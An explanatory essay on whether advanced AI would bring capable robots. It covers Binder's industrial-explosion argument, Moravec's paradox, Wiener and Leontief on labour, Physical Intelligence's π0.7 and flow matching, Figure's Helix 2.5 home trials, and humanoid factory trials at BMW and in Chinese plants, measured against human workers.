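# Robots and advanced AI: what capable machines would mean for human work and human control

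## The claim that advanced AI brings capable robots, and the terms it uses

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. Examples include welding arms in car plants, driverless cars, and humanoids, which have a torso, two arms and a roughly human reach, and move on legs or wheels. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. This definition doesn't include bodies or machinery, but a number of researchers expect that AGI, if anyone builds it, will soon lead to capable robots that first help human workers and later replace them. That expectation depends on several steps, some much more certain than others.

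### The argument, step by step

One of the fullest recent versions comes from Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He is a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving and writes as an advocate, though he concedes that current systems are not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job failed. Set out as premises, his case runs roughly like this:

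1. Control: an AI that can do every remote job has mastered the planning, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control that it takes to operate a machine.
2. Hardware: machines under competent control can already do skilled physical work.
3. Cost: a robot, together with the computing that steers it, would cost far less than the labour it replaces.
4. Adoption: nobody could keep such machines out everywhere for long.
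5. So if AGI arrives, people will find capable robots worth building, and will build a great many.

The argument depends mostly on the control premise. Binder supports it by pointing to remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation, which require a grasp of how objects fit, move and respond. This inference is a bit hasty, because an engineer at a screen can spend an hour on one bracket, and an animator never has to react when a wet jar starts to slip. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, supports the premise more directly because it is a remote job. If we take "every remote job" literally, AGI can by definition do what the pilot of an underwater manipulator does.

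However, that route makes AGI harder to reach. An AI that took over accounting, law and programming but could not guide a robot's gripper would change the economy enormously, yet it would not meet the definition or lead to capable robots.

Decades of experience support the hardware premise. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and they have also built undersea structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery at a distance. Good control makes up for a poor hand, as in Binder's example of amputees who farm and weld with a split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch.

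This record shows that such work is possible, but not that it is economical. Binder himself says that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. This is partly because teleoperation adds the cost of a machine without removing the operator's wage, which an AI operator would remove. But the history would also fit with remote manipulators being slower and clumsier than a person on the spot, and in that case an AI operator would be clumsy too.

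Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks. The price is plausible. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-size one for $20,000. The assumption about performance is generous. A robot that works 40 hours a week at half a person's pace would save $600 a week and take nearly a year to pay for itself, not counting repairs, electricity or computing. That is still quick for factory equipment. But if someone on full wages has to stand by the machine, it never pays for itself. The cost premise therefore depends much more on how rarely the robot needs help than on its price.

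The adoption premise rests on competition between places. If one American state bans the robots, the factories move to another state, and if the United States gives them up, China gains the larger industrial base. Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but doubts that it can stop it. That may well be right for the world as a whole over decades, but a union contract might still hold a machine back for years at a particular plant or port, and that delay matters to the people who work there.

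### Beside people, equal to them, or better without them

"Capable robots" can mean robots at three very different levels of ability. At the first, robots do some of the tasks in a job, while people working beside them set them up, clear jams and handle anything unusual. At the second, robots match people, so an employer could give any physical job to either. At the third, robots outperform people, and having a person on a production line only slows it down.

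The last of these stages does not have to wait for the one before it. Binder argues that production demands dexterity because engineers designed every process around workers with hands. A robot need not grip a drill if someone bolts the drill to its arm, just as programming agents do not type on keyboards. Robots could then outdo people in a factory laid out for machines and still be worse than a teenager at tidying an unfamiliar kitchen. Binder also expects that factories might hire more people while the first wave of robots is being built, so work beside people could expand just before it shrinks. His growth estimates, in which output doubles about once a year, assume full automation, meaning that machines can do every task in production, including building more machines.

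The three claims need different evidence. A warehouse where robots carry shelves to human packers strongly supports the modest claim but barely supports the other two.

### What a robot consists of

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), formally defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. The robot includes its control system. The draft fourth edition keeps that core wording. The definition covers factory arms that sense little beyond the angles of their own joints.

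A robot has three kinds of parts. Sensors, such as cameras, laser rangefinders and touch pads, take measurements. Actuators, mostly electric motors, produce movement. The controller is the computer and software that turn measurements into commands for the motors. *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949) gives an early and still good description of this arrangement. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed feeding the readings of photoelectric cells and thermometers into a small, fast computing machine, which would send numbers out to turn shafts. Further sensors would measure the shafts' positions and send them back to the computer, a process called feedback. For example, if a gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of a cup, the next camera image shows the error and the controller corrects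 it.

Robots can be autonomous to different degrees. In teleoperation, a person decides every movement. With more autonomy, the person names a goal, such as "pick up the red part", and the controller works out the motion. With still more, the robot works alone and a person steps in when it fails. Engineers call it an intervention when someone must help, correct or restart the robot. The time between interventions is a better measure of a robot's independence than any label its maker gives it.

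Robots also differ in where their movements come from. A conventional industrial robot, usually behind a fence, repeats motions that an engineer has specified in advance at great expense. If a part arrives tilted, the arm closes on the wrong spot. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasted two kinds of program in *The Universal Robot* (1991). He expected early general-purpose robots to run on lists of the form "do A, then B, then C". A later generation would have several alternatives at each step, each with a number that sets how strongly the program favours it. Collisions would lower the numbers of recent choices and successes would raise them. In his example, a kitchen robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef with its right hand gradually switches to its left.

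Present-day learned control also adjusts numbers in light of results, but on a vastly larger scale. Engineers record people teleoperating robots, then train a neural network to produce similar movements from similar camera images. A robot foundation model is one large network that learns many tasks on many machines in this way and takes instructions as well as images. Binder reports that such systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. It remains disputed whether recordings can supply enough data and dexterity for physical work in general.

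### Moravec's paradox

Tasks that are easy for people can be very hard for machines, and vice versa. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, has long given roboticists a reason to distrust the control premise.

By 1965, Moravec wrote, computers ran programs that proved theorems, solved calculus problems and played good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers so that the programs could deal with real objects. The reasoning programs performed about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether. Moravec ranked their performance well below that of a six-month-old child. The gap remained two decades later, when Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level but needed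 someone to type in the moves. A machine to find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

Moravec concluded that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", and gave an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than a hundred thousand years old, and we are not especially good at it. It looks impressive only because we had nothing to compare ourselves with before computers. Moravec roughly estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about level in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

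If he was right, an AI's skill at desk work is very weak evidence of its skill at manual work. Concluding that an AI can load a dishwasher because it can do taxes repeats the mistake of the 1970s.

Moravec thought the gap was temporary and largely due to limited computing power. He expected robots to develop through something like the stages of animal evolution, with machines that learn by conditioning around 2010 to 2020 and machines that rehearse tasks in simulation around 2020 to 2030. Reasoning programs would be added last. After 2050, he wrote, robots "could replace human beings in every essential task". This is the strongest form of the claim, even though the main doubt about it is named after him. He estimated that the first generation, due between 2000 and 2010, would need a billion operations a second to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. Ordinary computers passed that speed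 early in that decade, but the robots did not appear, so raw computing power was not all that was missing.

Binder answers that the methods have changed. He says the general-purpose training that worked on language and vision also works on manipulation. Vision, he adds, was on the hard side of Moravec's divide, so its success seems to weaken the paradox on that point.

People cannwrite down how they catch a ball, so a programmer who must specify every step has no description to work from. A network that learns from recordings does not need one. The laundry and cardboard box examples do weaken the paradox, but they are only two tasks, and Binder gives no speeds or failure rates for them.

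### The factory without employees, and the horses

People worried about this long before the evidence existed. On 13 August 1949, Wiener sent his description of the sensing and computing machine to Walter Reuther, head of the American car workers' union. He had refused to advise a large corporation on automatic controls because he thought the technique would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees". He told Reuther that machines were about to replace labour "on the level not of energy, but of judgment", and warned that workers who compete with slave labour, human or mechanical, must accept the conditions of slave labour. He suggested that the union either help make the machines and secure the profits for workers, or try to suppress the idea, and he offered to support either course. The two men stayed in touch, and SNAC's archive record *Norbert Wiener papers, 1949-1952* lists a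 folder of their correspondence.

Wiener guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or in as little as two if war sped things up. Twenty years later, people were still assembling American cars. Part of the reason was probably that setting up the machine for each industrial purpose was, as his own letter noted, "a very skilled task". The expense of this programming kept industrial robots to repetitive work for decades. Learned control matters to the argument because it might remove that expense.

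The economist Wassily Leontief pointed out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) that if tractors replace farm horses while the harvest stays constant, the "productivity" of horses, measured as harvest per horse, climbs steadily. Rising output per worker therefore does not prove that workers are safe from replacement.

Leontief took the comparison further in a 1983 chapter, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He argued that smaller rations of oats could have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors, and lower wages can delay the replacement of workers by machines, but only for a while, since the machines keep improving and horses and workers need a minimum to live on. He also argued that a worker who loses one job will not necessarily find another, just as a redundant horse would not. People had escaped the horses' fate until then because powerful machinery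 needed people to guide it, and demand for that work pushed wages up for two centuries. He thought computers would take over the guidance too.

Whether the horse comparison applies depends on which of the three strengths of the claim holds. Where robots work beside people, somebody still has to guide them, and wages could rise as they did in the age of steam. The comparison applies only once robots equal people. Leontief was also more cautious than the comparison suggests. In 1979 he wrote that human beings "are not horses; they can reason", and that in a democracy they can vote. He wanted them to vote for shorter hours and for income from outside the market. In 1983 he limited the threat to workers who follow specific instructions, and he exempted creative imagination.

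### Where the premises meet evidence

The most direct tests of control and hardware are π0.7 (a robot foundation model from Physical Intelligence), humanoids on factory lines, and driverless taxis. Trials in which a general AI model directs a robot come closest to testing the control premise as Binder states it, because the skills of desk work have to carry over to a machine. Growth calculations assume the control premise holds and estimate what cheap, self-reproducing machinery would lead to.

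Resistance at Hyundai and in the US ports, proposals to tax robots, and safety rules for humanoids that share a workspace with people all challenge the premise that capable robots will be adopted. Studies of industrial robots show what happened to jobs and wages when machines could do only part of the work, while wage models are attempts to describe an economy in which machines can do all of it. Leontief's reassurance that people can vote has to be tested separately, by asking whether citizens keep their political power once governments no longer need them as workers or soldiers.

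## How learned models control robots: Physical Intelligence's π0.7

π0.7 is a robot foundation model that the American company Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. It turns camera images and written instructions into movements for several kinds of robot arm. The company's researchers wanted one model that could fold laundry, make espresso and peel a cucumber without extra training for each job, and that could also manage some jobs for which they had recorded no examples. This makes it a fairly direct test of the control premise, since a robot that only repeats what people have shown it would be of little use in a new kitchen or factory.

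Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe the design and the experiments. They work for the company, which ran all the tests itself.

### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone asks a two-armed robot controlled by π0.7 to peel vegetables. The model receives pictures from a front camera, a camera on each wrist and sometimes a rear camera. It can also receive up to six earlier frames from each camera, taken a second apart, which help it keep track of what has already happened. Its other inputs are the robot's joint angles and text that names the whole task ("peel vegetables") and the next step ("pick up the peeler").

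All of this goes into a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from web images and text how pictures relate to words. Physical Intelligence started from a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This gives the robot some knowledge that no roboticist had to record, such as what a peeler looks like. Because a vision-language model produces words rather than the numerical commands that control motors, a second network with 860 million parameters, the "action expert", takes in the larger network's internal signals and produces the movements.

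The action expert generates 50 small steps at a time. Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, so one of these "action chunks" covers a second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before a new chunk, based on fresh images, replaces the rest. It therefore corrects its course two or three times a second. This is Wiener's feedback loop, with a very large network generating the movements. A simple conventional program handles the fastest part of the control, driving each joint towards the angle set by the model.

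Computing a chunk takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. The robot must keep moving while it waits, so the researchers simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training, and the model learned to continue smoothly from movements already under way.

Two more networks can help π0.7. One has the same design and breaks the task into steps. The other is a "world model" with 14 billion parameters, which generates an image of what the cameras should see a few seconds later if the step goes well, such as a gripper closed around the handle of the peeler. The image can show details that the words leave out, such as where to grasp. Generating one takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s. Binder's six-week payback figure doesn't include computing, and five data-centre processors would add significantly to the cost of a $30,000 robot. The four H100s could perhaps serve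 three robots, since each robot needs a new image only about every four seconds.

### Flow matching

Good recordings of the same task often differ, which creates a problem for the action expert. Suppose a cup stands in the robot's way. Half of the operators steered the gripper 1 cm to the left of the centre line (−1) and half 1 cm to the right (+1). A network that only minimised its average squared error would output the average, 0, and the gripper would hit the cup.

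Flow matching gets around this by teaching the network to turn random numbers into plausible movements. In training, the computer takes a recorded movement *a*, draws random noise *ε*, and mixes the two in a proportion *τ* between 0 and 1:

x_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network *v* sees the mixture, the value of τ, the robot's observations *o* and the prompt *C*. It has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the movement, which is a − ε. In its standard form, the training objective is to make this quantity as small as possible:

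L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(x_τ, τ, o, C) − (a − ε) ‖²

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and E for the average over recordings, noise and values of τ. If the recorded movement is 1, the noise 0.5 and τ 0.4, the mixture is 0.7 and the correct output is 0.5. A network that outputs 0.2 has a squared error of 0.09, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. In π0.7 the movement is a list of 50 steps for every joint, but the calculation is the same.

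Different recordings could have produced the same mixture, so the network's best prediction is an average over all the candidates. When the mixture is mostly noise, that average points to the middle. Later, when less noise remains, a mixture close to +1 can only have come from an operator who went right, so the average points clearly to the right.

To produce a new movement, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in five steps, each covering a fifth of the way. The table shows what a perfectly trained network would do in the cup example if the noise follows a standard bell curve and the first draw is 0.5.

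| τ | Position | Predicted direction | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 1.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 2.02 | 1.00 |

The position drifts towards the cup, slows, and then moves to the right. A first draw of −0.5 would end at −1.00 in the same way. Almost every draw leads the gripper past the cup on one side or the other.

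In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) call flow matching the current default in leading systems. They note that predicting movements directly is faster and works well for narrow jobs, as one would expect when all the recordings use the same strategy.

Researchers also warn that attaching an untrained action expert can damage what the vision-language model has already learned. Physical Intelligence therefore blocks the action expert's error signals from reaching the vision-language model. That model learns about movement separately, by predicting a compressed code for each recorded action.

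### Learning from poor recordings

Recording robots is slow and expensive, and designers often throw out clumsy attempts so that a network will not copy them. Ai and colleagues kept such attempts in π0.7's training data, which includes failed demonstrations and attempts that earlier models made on their own, as well as videos of people doing tasks and material from the web.

Physical Intelligence labeled each robot recording with details of how the attempt went. One label gives the attempt's length, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. Human annotators added a quality score from 1 to 5 and marked where the robot made a mistake, such as missing a grasp. For the vegetable-peeling robot, the prompt might specify a length of 8,000 steps (2 minutes 40 seconds), quality 5 and no mistakes.

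Suppose 70 of 100 shirt-folding recordings are sloppy. A network trained on them without labels learns the whole mixture and will fold sloppily most of the time. If each recording is labeled with a quality score, the network learns how folding that scores 2 differs from folding that scores 5, and the user can always ask for 5. The sloppy recordings are still useful because they show how cloth moves and what a shirt looks like after a missed grasp. They also include examples of recovering from mistakes, which recordings of perfect folding would lack.

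The researchers can also amplify the effect of the labels. The network computes one direction with the labels and one without them, then the difference is multiplied by a weight and added to the first. If the values are 1.0 with the labels and 0.8 without them, a weight of 1.7 gives 1.0 + 1.7 × 0.2 = 1.34.

Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training eight models from scratch on laundry folding. They ranked the recordings by quality and speed, then trained models with and without labels on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Unlabelled models could get worse as poorer recordings were added, whereas labelled ones kept improving. Each pair of models learned from the same recordings, so this is good evidence that the labels caused the difference, though it covers only one task. In a second comparison, on laundry, espresso and box building, removing either the labels or the robots'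 own attempts worsened the results, especially throughput, the number of successes per hour.

### π*0.6 and practice

A network that imitates people is unlikely to operate a robot better than they do. People improve at physical skills by practising, and reinforcement learning lets a machine do the same by adjusting its behaviour according to the results of its own attempts. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, a model trained this way on real tasks.

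The method, RECAP, combines human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by experts who step in when something goes wrong. Kadam and Parsa explain that one network, the value function, learns to estimate how well an attempt is going. The system then calculates each action's "advantage", which is how much better than expected the action turned out.

Suppose the value function measures progress in seconds and estimates that a half-folded shirt needs another 40. Two seconds later, after a clean grasp, it estimates 30. The expected estimate was 38, so the grasp has an advantage of 8 seconds. If the shirt had slipped and the estimate had risen to 50, the advantage would have been −12 seconds. The robot's control network learns from all these actions together with their advantages, and at run time it aims for actions with high advantages. This works like the quality labels, except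 that a network scores each action.

Physical Intelligence tried RECAP on three jobs: folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest, the robot's successes per hour more than doubled and its failure rate fell by about half, according to Kadam and Parsa, who repeat the developer's figures. Halving failures matters a good deal for the cost premise, because every failure may require a person.

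π0.7 then learned from recordings that π*0.6 had made while practising. The single general model did about as well as the separate π*0.6 specialists on all of these tasks, and completed more laundry and more boxes per hour. The researchers describe this as performance "out of the box", which is true in the sense that π0.7 needed no further training for each task. But an earlier model had already done the practising. The result shows that many skills fit into one network once robots have acquired them. It doesn't show that a robot can become fast and reliable at a new job without practice.

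### Folding a shirt with an unfamiliar arm

Physical Intelligence recorded most of its laundry-folding data on a small, light, two-armed robot. The company then asked π0.7 to fold a T-shirt with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and heavier and have imprecise grippers. The training data for these arms included other tasks, such as putting a pouch in a backpack, but no folding.

For comparison, the company recruited ten of its most experienced teleoperators. They averaged 375 hours at the controls and knew how to fold shirts with the small robot, but had never done it with the large one. Each made three attempts without practice. The shirt started flat on the table, and an attempt counted as a success only if the shirt had three folds, each aligned to within five inches, and its finished shape received the top score.

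The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 80%. On the points scale, which gives credit for partial folds, the operators averaged 90.9% and π0.7 85.6%. π0.7 used the world model's pictures in this test. Operators of the small robot had tilted the gripper, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the longer arms better.

I would be a mistake to read much into the near-tie.

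Thirty human attempts cannot produce a success rate of 80.6% (24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%), so the count or the percentage must be slightly off. The paper's text doesn't state how many attempts the model made. Even if it made 30, a score of 80% would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The human baseline is also low for judging whether robots can replace workers, because these operators were using an awkward machine for the first time, and a person folding a shirt by hand would hardly ever fail.

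The test does support the claim that skills can transfer between machines. If a company can record a job on a cheap, easy-to-use robot and then run it on a strong industrial arm, it needs far fewer recordings. Google reports something similar for Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in 2025. According to Kadam and Parsa, that model transfers skills between two different two-armed robots and a humanoid called Apollo, and reasons in words between its actions. In its paper, Google names the mechanism behind the transfer but does not describe how it works, so the claim is hard for outsiders to check.

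### The air fryer, with and without a coach

Generalisation can mean moving a familiar skill to a new arm or doing an unfamiliar job. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), gives most attention to an unfamiliar job involving an air fryer. Nobody had recorded a robot cooking a sweet potato in one. When told only to load the sweet potato into the air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job.

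A person then coached it in words, one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer", and the robot did much better. After several coached attempts, the researchers used the instructions to train the network that breaks tasks into steps. The robot could then do the job without a coach, and nobody had to teleoperate it. Ai and colleagues report that across five unfamiliar tasks, robots trained this way did roughly as well as robots with a live coach.

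Coaching works only if the robot follows instructions. Earlier models tended to repeat whatever the recordings showed in a given scene, regardless of what they were told to do. To test whether π0.7 did the same, the researchers asked the robot to put dishes in the bin and rubbish in the dish tub, the reverse of what the recordings had always shown. π0.7 complied much more often than its predecessors.

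To check how new the air fryer task was, the researchers searched their data and found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some recordings from DROID, a public collection made with a different arm. The vision-language model's web data presumably included air fryers too. Ai and colleagues concede that they cannot say for certain which tasks are unseen in such a large dataset. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining old pieces, and that the practical benefit is the same whether or not a task is entirely new. That seems right for a kitchen, where most new jobs combine reaching, opening, lifting and placing, but it is less reassuring for a job that needs a movement the recordings don't contain.

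The robot could already open, lift and place things, but it needed the coach to give it a workable order in which to do them. A general AI that is good at planning might do this instead of a person. So an AI's skill at desk work may carry over to physical work more easily than Moravec's paradox suggests, provided that another system has already learned the movements from robot data.

π0.7's success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. At 90%, a robot that handles 20 shirts an hour fails on about two of them, and someone has to notice and fix each failure.

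### Helix 2.5 and video of people

High scores in a developer's own laboratory can be misleading. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models of this type score almost perfectly on standard benchmarks but fail when the scene changes slightly. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tried to rule out this weakness in Helix 2.5, which it presented in September 2026, by testing the model in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had collected no data.

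According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), the humanoid had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels so that the corners met to within an inch, or make a bed, all within time limits. An attempt succeeded only if the robot completed the whole task without a safety intervention. For each task, Figure used the same version of the model in every home, and it set the scoring rules in advance.

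Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives the result as 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%. This is a much larger sample than the shirt test, and the rules leave less room for flattering interpretation, but the rate is still poor for a household appliance. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports Figure's caution that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. It adds that the robots had been trained on these three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. The 56% and π0.7's 60% to 80% therefore measure different things, and comparing them would not show which model is better.

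Helix 2.5 had first learned from Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks, and this training evidently contributed to its ability. Figure trained a second model with the same design and task recordings but no Index videos, and in blind evaluations it succeeded only 9% of the time (Леви gives 8.3%).

It is harder to say how much the model learned from Index, because the weaker model started from random numbers. Most developers start from a vision-language model that already contains a lot of information about objects and rooms. Figure did this with its previous system, Helix 02. The comparison shows that Index is much better than no preparation. To know whether it is better than the usual preparation, we would need a third model that started from ordinary web data. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results are company figures without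 independent peer review.

Figure's *Project Go-Big* had already reported that Helix, trained only on human video, learned to walk through cluttered rooms by following conversational instructions. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models become able to learn robot skills from human video as they grow. Reports from two competing companies make the finding more credible, though both have a commercial interest in it.

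### Brooks's objection: touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum cleaner company iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay that humanoid robots will not learn dexterity by watching people. People rely constantly on the thousands of touch sensors in their hands, and even striking a match is difficult with numb fingertips. Video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or when an object begins to slip, so a network trained on it misses the most important information. Brooks added that learning succeeded in vision and speech partly because engineers already knew how to capture and prepare images and sound, and that they have no comparable tradition for touch.

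π0.7 is awkward for the strongest version of this objection. Its inputs are camera images and joint positions, its hands are simple two-fingered grippers, and it still peels vegetables, folds shirts and prepares espresso. Cameras on the wrists can show that cloth is slipping. Joint positions may also provide a crude sense of contact, because a gripper that stops before it has closed must have hit something.

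But these jobs tolerate imprecise handling. A shirt does not break if the gripper squeezes too hard, and the test allowed folds to be off by several inches. The Helix 2.5 test consisted of toys, towels and duvets, which tolerate even more imprecision. Neither experiment included the kind of task Brooks has in mind, such as fastening a small button or finding a key at the bottom of a bag.

Figure's own engineering supports Brooks on this point. *Introducing Helix 02* credits touch sensors and cameras in the palms for work that was "previously out of reach", including picking out single pills and dispensing exact volumes from a syringe. If Figure needed touch for fine work, video from phones and wearable cameras probably won't be enough for it. But if the claim holds up, it also means that robots can have useful touch sensors. Brooks's objection is then about how to collect recordings that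 include touch, which is slower and more expensive than collecting video, but not hopeless.

### Goldberg's objection: the data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots have no training data comparable in size to the text used to train a large language model. A person would need roughly 100,000 years to read that text. Goldberg doubts that video, simulation or teleoperation will close the gap soon. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work now, so that they can collect data on the job.

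The gap was large. According to Kadam and Parsa, π0, Physical Intelligence's first general model, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, a little over a year's worth. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 438 articles, still lists scarce data among the field's main difficulties.

Figure says in *Introducing Index* that more than 44,000 people a week were recording their chores and work for its app. The app was taking in 30 minutes of video every second, or 4.9 years of video a day. At this pace, Figure would need about 55 years to collect 100,000 years of video. It says it is on a path to 100 times that rate, which would cut the time to about seven months. These figures describe uploads before Figure removes bad, fraudulent and repetitive clips, so the usable total must be smaller. The videos also contain no motor commands, so a robot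 has to learn separately how to reproduce what it sees with its own body.

Hours may be the wrong measure of training data. Ai and colleagues trained one model without the most varied fifth of their robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did significantly worse on unfamiliar tasks, although both had learned from the same amount of data. If variety matters this much, a robot may not need 100,000 years of data, and methods that make poor recordings usable or share skills between machines reduce the requirement further. Nobody knows by how much, and π0.7's success rates on unfamiliar tasks suggest that it has not yet been trained on enough data.

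Goldberg's recommendation that firms improve the robots they deploy with data from the job has become something like company practice at Physical Intelligence. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October that outside firms could upload their own recordings and adapt the company's latest models to their robots. The offer implies that customers with particular jobs still expect to collect data for them, six months after the company introduced a model that was supposed to work out of the box. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "real-world robotic applications are not easy".

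## Humanoid robots on factory lines, measured against workers

A robot on a production line has to repeat one task for hours and keep pace with the rest of the plant. A humanoid that folds shirts well in a laboratory is of little use on the line if it takes twice as long as a worker or needs help every few minutes. Since 2025, several manufacturers have tried humanoids in production, mainly for loading and carrying parts. Most of the robots were slower than people, and the companies have published very little about how often the robots needed help.

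### Why a success rate is not enough

Cycle time is the number of seconds a robot needs for one repetition of a task. Unlike throughput, it doesn't count stops and failures. A robot with a 30-second cycle could in theory handle 120 parts an hour, but if it is stopped for six minutes of that hour and fumbles one part in ten, it handles about 97.

*Habilis-β* (2026), a paper from Tommoro Robotics, explains why laboratory success rates can mislead a buyer. In most tests, someone arranges the scene neatly before each attempt. During continuous work, a box that lands slightly crooked stays crooked and makes the next grasp harder, and small errors add up until the robot gets stuck.

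Tommoro's researchers had a humanoid do a logistics task for an hour. They recorded an intervention whenever the robot ran out of time or an operator had to stop it. With Tommoro's own model in control, the robot completed 124 tasks and needed help every 137 seconds on average, or about 26 times. With π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, it completed 19 tasks and needed help every 46 seconds. Tommoro had an interest in beating its rival, and an hour is a short test. But even with Tommoro's model, nobody could leave the robot alone for long.

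### BMW in Spartanburg

The best-known trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the company's Figure 02 humanoids took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres, and conventional robot arms then welded them. Over eleven months, the humanoids ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

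Figure set three targets. The robot had to finish a full cycle in 84 seconds, place all three parts correctly in over 99% of cycles, and get through each shift without an intervention. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that there were two robots and that Figure did not share how well they met these targets.

The published totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours works out to 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds. The required cycle time was 84 seconds, so the robots averaged about 56% of the required pace, although some of the shortfall may come from hours when the line had stopped or parts were late. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* puts the same average at just under 72 parts an hour and adds that carmakers publish almost no direct comparisons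 with workers.

The trial is more informative about durability. For a single machine on ten-hour shifts, 1,250 hours is 25 working weeks, which is a serious test for a walking robot. The forearm failed most often, because it packs many moving parts into a small, hot space. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model and retired Figure 02.

BMW has since given Figure 03 a harder job. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* explains that parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to put them in a trolley in the order workers will fit them to cars. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a "first demonstration", and neither company gives a speed or success rate for it. Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, told visiting reporters in June 2026 that the robots were still slower than people but improving fast, according to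 Vanguardia's *Robots humanoides*.

### Trials with a worker's time to compare

ZhaoFeng, a Chinese manufacturer of wheel bearings, uses about a dozen Kuavo humanoids, made by Leju Robotics, to load parts into machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that the robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per part and a skilled worker about 15, so the robot works at roughly 40% of the worker's speed. Its success rate is above 98%, which took about 15,000 practice grasps to reach because the hands could not hold the parts steadily at first, and oil stains and changing light caused problems that engineers could not fully simulate in a laboratory.

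After a year, the robots had run for about 1,000 hours and handled just over 60,000 parts. If 1,000 hours is the total for the whole group, each robot worked for about two 40-hour weeks. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it handled only about five parts an hour. Either way, the plant was not relying on them for much of its output.

UBTech, another Chinese maker, has given a similar estimate. Its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said the Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a human, and only in certain jobs, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. Ngo (2026), in *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*, adds that UBTech aims for 80% by 2027. Companies seldom play down their own products, so Tam's estimate is more believable than most figures in this field.

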